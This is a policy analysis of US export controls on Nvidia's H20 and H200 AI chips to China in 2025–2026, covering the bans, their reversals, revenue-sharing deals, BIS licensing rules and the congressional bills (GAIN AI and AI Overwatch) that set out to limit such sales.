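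The claim doesn't hold for every kind of inference, because the chip's arithmetic speed eventually becomes the limit when an operator serves many users in one pass. If the model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, one token takes about 140 billion operations. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it can generate at most about 2,100 tokens a second across all users. The H100 could reach about 14,000. By this rough calculation, the H20 generates more tokens than the H100 until about 44 people are using the chip at once. With 100 users, the H100 would generate more than twice as many as the H20.

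The H20 compares better with the H100 in long conversations because it has more memory left for each user's working data. After loading this model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes free, compared with 10 on the H100.

Arithmetic speed matters most in training, because a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights. By that measure, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The Institute for Progress calculated that the Chinese company Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train its Hunyuan-Large model on about 2,700 H20s, compared with three to six weeks on the same number of H100s.

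Developers now use inference to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to write many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that worked. Models can also write training data for other models, and they often solve harder problems if they write out more reasoning first. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued in March 2025 that these uses made inference chips important for advancing AI as well as for serving customers.

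### The ban of April 2025

By then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. The Institute for Progress called this more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis and then the world's largest AI cluster. But that comparison counts chips, and Colossus used H100s, which are much faster at arithmetic than H20s. The order equalled about 200,000 H100s, or one Colossus, in arithmetic speed, and about 1.6 million H100s in memory bandwidth. It therefore looked more alarming if memory bandwidth mattered more than arithmetic speed.

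On 11 April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to restrict the H20 before Nvidia could fill the orders. The request seemed unlikely to succeed, because NPR had reported two days earlier that the administration had backed away from a ban after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida club.

The Institute for Progress thought BIS could act without writing a new rule. The 2022 supercomputer control already covered any system with 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing power within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s would reach that speed, and the Institute estimated they would fit in about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over nearly 500 separate clusters.

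The Institute reached 2,700 by counting a faster, less precise kind of 32-bit arithmetic. With the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, the number is about 4,500, still far below an order of 1.3 million. The Institute's evidence that Tencent had already broken the rule was weaker, because Tencent's published instructions mentioned H20s only for fine-tuning, a late and much smaller stage of training. However, a separate analysis supported the Institute's reading.

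On 14 April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China "for the indefinite future", and Nvidia disclosed this the next day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025), officials worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement using its power to restrict a single company's sales by letter. A licence requirement isn't formally a ban, but Nvidia stopped shipping the H20 to China, and almost everyone called the requirement a ban.

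It is hard to tell who persuaded the administration to ban the H20. The Institute for Progress published its paper on the day Nvidia disclosed the ban, too late to have prompted it. The House Select Committee on China noted in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) that the ban closely followed its own report on DeepSeek, but the Congressional Research Service dates that report to 16 April, a day after the news broke.

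Anthropic called the ban "an important step" in its April comments on the diffusion rule. According to NBC Miami, Nvidia held that more controls would stifle competition and could make American technology less competitive.

### The reversal during talks on rare earths

China had limited exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons. After Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American companies, the United States lifted its licence requirements for chip-design software in early July. Less than two weeks later, NVIDIA announced that it was applying to resume sales of the H20. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, and the company said it had an assurance that the licences would be granted. Huang also gave the news on Chinese state television, according to *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (Kurtenbach,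 2025).

Lutnick said the H20 was part of the negotiations over rare earths. Five Senate Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, objected that the government shouldn't trade away technological advantages as if they were ordinary concessions. They also complained that nobody had consulted Congress.

ARI was in an awkward position, because it had used the trade dispute as an argument for the ban. In its April letter, it noted that China was restricting rare earths and suggested that chip limits would give Trump "additional leverage". After Trump used that leverage in July by reversing the ban, ARI organised a protest letter, which ended with the claim that the H20 was "not a question of trade".

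### Twenty signatures

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published the letter, addressed to Lutnick and dated 28 July 2025. Its 20 signatories described themselves as policymakers and professionals with a background in national security.

| How they appear on the letter | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Safety-oriented advocacy group | Brad Carson (ARI) |
| Technology and innovation think tanks | Tim Fist (Institute for Progress), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Michael A. Brown (ITIF) |
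| Defence and foreign-policy think tanks | Mark Montgomery and Craig Singleton (FDD), Michael Sobolik (Hudson Institute), Liza Tobin (Center for a New American Security) |
| Conservatives who favour industrial policy | Oren Cass (American Compass), Julius Krein (*American Affairs*) |
| Finance and consulting | Kyle Bass (Hayman Capital), James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting) |
| Former government posts only | Stewart Baker, Diana Banks Thompson, David Feith, Peter Mattis, Morgan Plummer, Matt Pottinger, Satya Thallam, Lloyd Thrall |

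Carson's organisation is the only plainly safety-oriented one on the list, though the Institute for Progress also has staff working on AI security. Most of the other signatories had worked on China or defence. The letter is therefore good evidence that a safety group could organise hawks, but weaker evidence of a coalition between two equal camps.

The signatories also disagreed about markets. Cass founded American Compass to argue against free-market orthodoxy on the right. In a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, he compared the sales to earlier decisions by American companies to give China technology in the hope of a lasting market there. He said China had "duped" those companies and discarded them once it had its own suppliers. Analysts from Hudson and the Foundation for American Innovation, which are friendlier to private business,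 also signed. Brown signed too, although ITIF's published work opposed broad chip controls. His signature shows that the free-market side was divided, but it doesn't commit ITIF to the letter.

The signatories made four arguments.

**The H20 would help China build advanced AI.** They wrote that it beat even the H100 at inference, which both American and Chinese labs expected to drive the next improvements in AI. This is a national-security argument about keeping a technological lead. The comparison with the H100 was too sweeping, but the argument requires only that the H20 was much better than anything else Chinese developers could buy in quantity. Huawei's best chip was well behind the H100.

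**Making H20s for China would reduce America's supply of chips.** Nvidia builds the H20 with many of the same components and in many of the same factories as its newer Blackwell chips, and American companies wanted more Blackwells than it could make. This argument is mainly economic. The signatories cited research that projected American data centres would need 90% of the world's chips up to 2030. They thought such a large share was unlikely, and if the projection was too high, it is poor evidence of how severe the shortage would be. The argument is also stronger for the new H20s that Chinese companies would have gone on ordering than for those Nvidia had already made, because selling existing chips would take nothing from future Blackwell production.

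The signatories expected the People's Liberation Army to use H20s, and the models that ran on them, for autonomous weapons, surveillance and faster battlefield decisions, even though the named buyers were civilian companies. They cited an American official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. They didn't estimate how many H20s the military would use or what it would lack without them.

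**Giving way once would weaken other controls.** Allies might doubt American resolve, Beijing might ask for more, and the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips might expect similar treatment. This argument is about foreign policy and national security, and it would apply even if the H20 were a mediocre chip. It gained some support by August, when China was reportedly pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed for its own AI chips, according to the Congressional Research Service.

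None of the four is about AI safety in the sense ARI was founded to address. The signatories didn't mention accidents, loss of control over AI systems, or terrorists using AI to make weapons. Autonomous weapons appear in the letter only as something the Chinese army might acquire. The closest thing to a safety argument was in a footnote to the Institute for Progress paper they cited. According to the footnote, leading models completed 5% of a set of test cyberattacks in late 2023 and a third of them a year later, and had started to outperform expert virologists on a test of laboratory skills.

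Carson probably left such risks out for tactical reasons. He was writing to a commerce secretary who cared about beating China, alongside people whose authority came from defence work. But the omission also hid a difference between the camps, because the supply argument is for giving scarce chips to American developers, which does little for someone worried about AI in general.

### "Obsolete", or good enough to be addictive

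Officials defended the sales with arguments that are hard to reconcile. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*. Trump called it obsolete and said China already had the same thing under another name. Lutnick made nearly the opposite case, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build and sell Chinese developers enough that they would "get addicted" to American technology, which won't work if Huawei already makes an equivalent chip.

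Nvidia told Nextgov that the criticism was misguided and that the H20 wouldn't improve anyone's military capabilities. It added that the administration could see and control every sale. Nvidia didn't explain how officials would know what a Chinese company did with the chips after delivery, which was the critics' main concern.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July, ten days before the joint letter. He said the H20 was far better than the chips China could make in large numbers, and thought this comparison mattered, rather than Sacks's comparison with the better chips Americans could buy. He asked Commerce to keep the ban and adopt a "floating technical benchmark", a limit just above China's own capability that would rise as Chinese chips improved.

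Moolenaar's proposal resembles Lutnick's policy more than their argument suggests. Both men would have allowed some sales and based the limit on what China could make, but they disagreed about how much better than Chinese chips American exports could be. Moolenaar even accepted part of the market-access argument, since the House Select Committee on China said his benchmark would help hold down Chinese companies' market share. A limit that rises each time Huawei improves its chips is a significant concession for someone who wants China to have as little computing power as possible.

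### Divisions among supporters of free markets

Apart from Nvidia's, the clearest case for selling the H20 came from people who already doubted that controls worked. Allowing the H20 was closer to the policy ITIF favored than the ban had been. But an article in *City Journal*, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, called the approval misguided. It described the chip as "formidable" for running models because of its fast memory and Nvidia's polished software. It also warned that most of the computing power for the 2030s had yet to be built, so the United States could still lose its lead.

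*A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues for the sales on the grounds that a country that can import only H20s can't build a competitive frontier model with them, so the chip is for deploying AI and not for developing it. In Leicht's view, earlier US policy had aimed to stop China from building its own frontier AI while leaving the rest of its economy free to grow. The paper argues that Beijing would take a ban on inference chips like the H20 as a sign that Washington had dropped that distinction and now wanted to hold back Chinese growth as well.

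This is a better argument than calling the H20 obsolete, because the chip is useful. Its weak point is the word "only", because Chinese labs also had legally bought H800s, as well as smuggled and rented chips. They could train a model on those and use H20s for the inference that reinforcement learning requires. Moolenaar's committee believed that DeepSeek had done something like this, and that the H20 was important to its R1 reasoning model. The more a developer depends on inference to improve a model, the harder it is to sell it chips for inference without also helping it with training.

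### The 15% payment

In August BIS began granting licences. Trump told reporters that he had wanted something for the country in return when Huang asked to sell the H20. Trump first asked for 20% of the revenue, and the two settled on 15%. AMD agreed to the same share for its MI308 chip. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) reports that officials at BIS, including some of its lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the news.

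There were two main legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The Constitution also forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has interpreted that clause broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export cargoes.

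The government could have called the 15% a user fee, a charge for a service it provides, which courts sometimes allow. But a user fee has to roughly match the cost of the service. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), which analyses a later charge on chips for China, explains that judges are less likely to accept a fee that rises with the value of the goods. Processing a licence for $1 billion of chips doesn't cost a thousand times as much as processing one for $1 million.

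The administration's best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay. One BIS official said the payment wasn't a condition of the licences, which might make it a separate agreement. Thea Kendler, who had run export licensing under Joe Biden, still thought the legal authority was "murky". Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security thought the courts would quite possibly strike the deal down, but somebody would have to sue first. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, since they could lose their licences if they won. Peter Harrell, another former Biden official, expected some other exporter to sue if such fees became routine.

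Hawks objected to the 15% charge even if it was legal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said the government should prohibit dangerous sales rather than profit from them. Moolenaar worried that the payment would give officials a reason to approve licences that would improve China's AI. The charge didn't change what the chip could do, so anyone who opposed the sales in July had no reason to accept them in August.

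Free traders also disliked the payment, because it worked like an export tax on two American companies. Nvidia wanted the sales, but it warned investors in a filing quoted by Fortune (2025) that a revenue share could raise its costs, bring lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay. Jeannette Chu of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group that lobbies for open trade, asked how the government would ensure it still judged licences on their merits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, presented the deal as a model for other companies.

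By late August the government hadn't published a rule requiring the payment. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief financial officer Colette Kress said officials had expressed only an "expectation" of receiving 15%. Some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia hadn't shipped any H20s under them, and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. Kress thought Nvidia might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if the politics improved, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. She left those sales out of the company's forecast. Nvidia was already asking for permission to sell China a Blackwell chip, and Trump had said he might allow a weakened one.

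## How did each camp respond to approved sales of Nvidia's H200?

On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. China hawks and safety-oriented groups objected, as they had when he allowed sales of the H20 that summer. Their case was stronger this time because Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the limits, while the H200 has more than three times the computing power that triggers the strictest controls.

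Trump said that Xi Jinping had "responded positively" and that the H200 sales would support American jobs, manufacturers and taxpayers, according to Fortune (2025). His approval excluded Nvidia's two newer generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia applauded the decision, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for.

### More than a better H20

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Tom's Hardware lists its specifications and those of AMD's MI325X, which the US government allowed on the same terms.

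| | H20 | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 20,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 256 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

For a single user of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H200 could produce about 69 tokens a second, a modest gain over the H20's 57. In training, one H200 does the work of nearly seven H20s, so a run that would take months on H20s would take weeks on the same number of H200s.

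The best argument for the earlier H20 sales, Anton Leicht's point that the chip was too weak for building frontier models, did not apply to the H200. The H200 would also have failed John Moolenaar's July 2025 test, which allowed only chips that were no more than slightly better than China's own.

### The rule of January 2026

BIS announced its new licensing policy on 13 January and published it two days later. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to sell such chips in China, but it would now judge them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's chip is 1% below the TPP limit. A chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia couldn't design a new one to fit the limits, as it had done with the H800 and the H20.

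The change applied only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from other countries, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Since Nvidia's manufacturer is in Taiwan, the chips would have to be shipped to the United States before going to China.

That detour served two purposes. One was testing, which required an American laboratory with no stake in the deal to check the speed and memory of a sample from each shipment. The check would show whether an exporter had shipped a better chip than the licence allowed, but not what the buyer would do with the chips.

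The other purpose was to collect the 25%, which the BIS rule doesn't mention. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the United States charged a 25% tariff on eligible chips when they entered the country on their way to China. The Constitution forbids export taxes, and an import tariff looks less like one than the 15% share of H20 revenue had. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a safety-oriented think tank, still expected legal challenges, and its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* predicted that the charge wouldn't raise a meaningful amount. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its best quarter, and 25% of that is $600 million, compared with the more than $5 trillion the federal government collects each year.

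Exporters had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans. This addressed the H20 letter's complaint about scarce chips, at least on paper. Under a strict reading, the requirement was nearly impossible to meet while Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, because a factory making H200s could arguably have been making newer chips. It would be easier to meet for chips already in stock.

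The remaining conditions applied to the buyers, who had to screen their own customers, keep the chips physically secure and keep out military users. If they rented the chips out, the exporter had to give BIS a list of customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Those customers needed BIS's permission before giving anyone unknown to BIS the weights of models they had trained.

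### What the 50% limit allows

BIS limited the total computing power of each chip model exported to China and Macau to half the total that American customers had received of the same model. The American total is counted from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States to the date of the licence application. The limit doesn't reset each year, and it rises by one H200 for every two that American customers receive.

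Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS (2026) estimated that the rule would let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, which implies that American customers had received about 1.8 million. They counted in equivalents because the rule covers several chips, each with its own limit, and an MI325X has as much computing power as 1.3 H200s. Their estimate was for January 2026. The limit would rise as American customers bought more of the covered chips, though slowly if they were mostly buying Blackwells by then. IAPS wrote more loosely that BIS was in effect giving China "millions" of advanced chips.

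The higher figure of about 2 million measures Chinese demand and involves no assumption about the rule. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) gives it as the number of H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered for 2026. For Nvidia to fill those orders within the limit, American customers would have had to receive at least 4 million H200s. The CNAS figure is therefore the better guide to what the rule allowed.

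Egan and Sanders estimated that even 900,000 H200s would have been more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year. ChinaTalk very roughly estimated that the computing power available to Chinese companies in April 2026 equalled 2.8 million H100s, so the permitted H200s would have added about a third. The 900,000 chips were also 18 times what the AI diffusion rule would have let Poland or Portugal buy under ordinary licences over three years.

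CNAS pointed out that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the limit at any time. An application that does not meet the conditions is again subject to a presumption of denial, which officials can override.

### Hawks, safety groups and Anthropic

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on 14 January, the day after BIS announced the rule. Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, said the administration was on the "wrong track" and that the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's green light for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire* (2026). He listed nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare among the areas that would benefit. He also said a shortage of advanced chips was the main thing stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI.

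There is good evidence that China is short of computing power. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist had just given China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly because it lacks computing power. It is much harder to say how much H200s would improve any weapon on Pottinger's list.

Chris McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, called the rule strategically incoherent and unenforceable. He argued that no policy could at once permit these sales, be practical to enforce and protect national security, and concluded that the United States should sell China no AI chips. That position is stricter than the Biden administration's controls, which did not restrict the H20.

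IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly had. It also argued that nobody could separate the buyers from China's armed forces, which had issued dozens of tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. A China hawk could have made either argument. As with the H20 letter, a safety-oriented group opposed chip sales mainly by describing what China would gain.

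Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison is exaggerated, since most H200s would be used for everyday tasks such as answering customers' questions and writing software, and nuclear weapons have no everyday use. But it fits his belief that a country with millions of such chips could gain a lasting military advantage.

Some conservative organisations were just as opposed. FDD and American Compass endorsed the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to let Congress review and block such sales, and American Compass praised it as "how America First policy looks". Elected Republicans were more careful. Michael McCaul of Texas told the January hearing that China stole a lot of American technology but "we don't have to sell it to them", without naming the H200. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that most Republicans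 avoided criticising Trump in public, though several members and staff in both chambers were unhappy. Democrats were openly critical. Gabe Amo of Rhode Island compared the sales to giving an opponent "our coordinates in the middle of a battle".

### Can BIS check what happens in China?

BIS can check some of the conditions from Washington by looking at American sales figures and reading a laboratory's report. But the conditions meant to keep chips away from the Chinese military depend on what companies do inside China after delivery. Egan and Sanders called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". A buyer could move the chips or let somebody else use them, and the most likely buyers had documented links to the armed forces. A week later, CNAS (2026) quoted Egan as telling a Taiwanese broadcaster that preventing military use was "virtually impossible".

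IAPS agreed, writing that BIS would have "almost zero leverage" once the chips arrived. That slightly overstates the problem, because BIS could block a dishonest buyer's next batch, which would matter to a company short of chips. But the threat works only if BIS finds out about the dishonesty. American officials need Beijing's permission to inspect sites in China, and Esposito and Sergi say getting it can take weeks.

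Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Joe Biden, told the hearing that the rule would give Commerce a lot of new work and leave it relying on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their customers. BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year, but each would include a list of remote users, a security plan and sales data that somebody would have to verify.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* was less categorical. It also said that the policy was hard to enforce and would help China build better frontier models, but described a real trade-off between security and commercial competitiveness.

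### Mast's praise for the safeguards

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the hearing and had introduced the AI Overwatch Act, called the customer-screening provisions "significant". In his opening remarks, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), he warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there "freely".

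Mast explained his position in a February speech reported by The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican policy group. "I don't think Congress has any business telling our chip companies where to sell," he began, but he made an exception for AI chips because of their military importance. Like other market-oriented hawks, he wanted to treat the chips like weapons, which American companies sell abroad after the government has reviewed the buyer. A person with this view can welcome BIS's conditions and still want Congress to supervise them. McGuire could not welcome the conditions because he thought they would fail no matter who supervised them.

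### The case for the sales

Officials had called the H20 obsolete, but they could hardly say the same of the H200. David Sacks argued that selling American chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling efforts to catch up. Pottinger called this argument a "fantasy". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that controls should change as technology does, and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology companies. In February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia "must live with" the licensing terms.

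Nvidia said America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved commercial business". Huang had estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year.

Among market-oriented groups, ITIF had made the general argument seven months before Trump's decision. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supported keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but called cutting American firms off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The January rule tried to make the same distinction between military and civilian buyers, so the doubts about enforcement also apply to ITIF's position. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) took a milder line, regarding a complete economic break with China as impossible and the new licences as controls with conditions attached, not the end of controls.

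Sacks's argument also depended on China buying the chips. On the day of the announcement, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks himself had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

### Orders, licences and deliveries

That same week, Chinese customs authorities told their agents not to let H200s into the country. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing then agreed to import several hundred thousand, with the first going to three internet companies. By March, Beijing was giving large companies conditional approval and reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips too. McGuire thought Beijing's reluctance was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese developers needed the computing power so badly.

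By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and Quartz (2026) reported a limit of 75,000 chips for each, but none of the companies had received any. In July Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few".

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report from the same month that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, while steering companies towards Chinese chips for inference. Huawei's chips are weakest at training, which is also the use that most worried American hawks. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong.

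| Number of chips | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Almost 900,000 | H200-equivalents the US limit would allow, as estimated in January 2026 |
| More than 2 million | H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered for 2026 |
| 3.4 million | Nvidia and AMD chips in US licence applications, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 879,868 | Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved in that period |
| 0 | Approved chips shipped by 11 May 2026 |
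| About 10,000 each | H200s that several Chinese companies had received by November 2026 |
| About 600,000 | H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from under 1% the quarter before. Licensed sales over the two quarters can't have totalled much more than $3.5 billion. If Nvidia had sold all the chips in Hong Kong under licence, that would be less than $6,000 per chip. CNA's figures suggest that a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in late 2025, before prices tripled. Either the stockpile is smaller than CNA's two anonymous sources believed, or most of it reached Hong Kong by means other than licensed sales.

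Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* adds that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed chip of the H200's generation, so H200 sales may have been even lower.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no further sales in its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, after reports that US officials suspected a woman close to him of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him later that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A market analyst in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* guessed that Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. Beijing's import limits may have mattered as much, since Nvidia had little reason to send more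 chips to sit in Hong Kong.

### The licensing records

Two days after Kress's announcement, Mast published the government's licensing records for AI chips bound for China. The export control law let his committee release these records, which BIS normally withholds. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

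BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* puts the number approved at 879,868 and reports that the approved orders it lists were marked "not shipped". That number is close to the CNAS estimate of what the rule allowed, but this may be a coincidence, because the records count stronger and weaker chips equally.

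McGuire was astonished that more than 30% of the chips had gone to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That share is correct for approvals, but he spoke of chips "sent to China" and the records show no deliveries. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips. But only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales, as Eastland and Ford point out in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Pentagon added the other three in February, quickly withdrew that list, and added them again in June. Counting Tencent alone, the share is 17%.

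The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. A *New York Times* investigation found that some of the roughly two dozen companies BIS approved as buyers or server assemblers had ties to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. CNAS and IAPS had worried mostly about what would happen after delivery, but these findings raised doubts about the approval stage, when BIS had the most control because it could still refuse.

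The Commerce Department responded that its January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

The approvals seem to reflect a volume limit more than judgements about each buyer. Alibaba's suppliers asked to sell it about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, all from Nvidia. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list, but BIS approved everything requested for it, about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and as many from AMD. BIS approved roughly the same number from each chipmaker for ByteDance. The reported limit of 75,000 per company apparently applied to each chipmaker separately, so a buyer could double its allowance by ordering from both.

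## How did Congress try to limit chip sales, and who fought the bills?

BIS gets its licensing power from Congress, which can narrow that power by passing another law. In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties tried to narrow it through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it in December 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. Within two weeks, a Republican committee chairman introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of the strongest chips to China and require officials to justify any other chip sales there to Congress. A year later, the bill was close to becoming law.

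### American buyers first

Senators Jim Banks, a conservative Republican from Indiana, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sponsored the GAIN AI bill, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. According to Mondaq, a legal-news site, a chipmaker that wanted a licence to export advanced chips would have had to file a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers". It could have sold the chips to China or another country of concern only after American buyers had the first chance to buy them.

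The requirement to serve American customers first would have restricted sales to China most when chips were scarce. ARI pointed out that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. With a year-long queue at home, a company would have almost nothing left to sell to China, and the rule would work much like a ban. If chips were plentiful, it would block very few sales. That is an odd design for a hawk, because chips are just as useful to the Chinese military when no Americans are waiting for them. But it made the bill easy to support, since a senator could back it without having any view on how dangerous Chinese AI was.

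ARI and American Compass wrote jointly to the Senate in September 2025 to support the bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called it "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The chip companies and their customers had opposite interests. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, a news summary, lists Microsoft as a supporter and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents. Microsoft buys huge numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have gained from priority for American customers.

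The Senate passed its defence bill, which included GAIN AI, on 9 October 2025. The House version had nothing similar, so the negotiators merging the two versions had to decide whether to keep it. They released their text on 7 December without the measure, according to a press report reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). The next day Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

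Part of GAIN AI survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the rule adopted GAIN AI's core principles. But BIS wrote the rule and can change it at any time, whereas only Congress could have changed GAIN AI.

### The "doomer" label

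While the Senate was preparing to vote, Nvidia told Washington that the bill was the work of "AI doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity. It called the bill left-wing paranoia, though a Republican had proposed it. The term "doomer" comes from a quarrel in Silicon Valley between accelerationists, who want AI built quickly for its economic benefits, and people who fear the result. Both Nvidia's critics and its allies associate the second group with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members took up AI risk as a cause. Few people in Congress had followed the quarrel. Nvidia's attack shocked Republicans who supported the bill, and Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that he couldn't see how anyone could be against it.

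The label had some basis, because ARI is a safety-oriented group and lobbied for the bill, but it fits the other supporters badly. Banks and American Compass wanted American industry to come first, and Microsoft wanted chips. Even ARI publicly argued for the bill on grounds of competitiveness and security, as it had in the campaign against the H20. Nvidia also had an obvious commercial reason to fight the bill, whoever supported it.

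At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks, still angry a year later, then told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. According to Eastland, Huang answered that he didn't know the details of GAIN AI and didn't recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, though he had called it that in front of reporters.

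### Which chips the AI Overwatch Act covers

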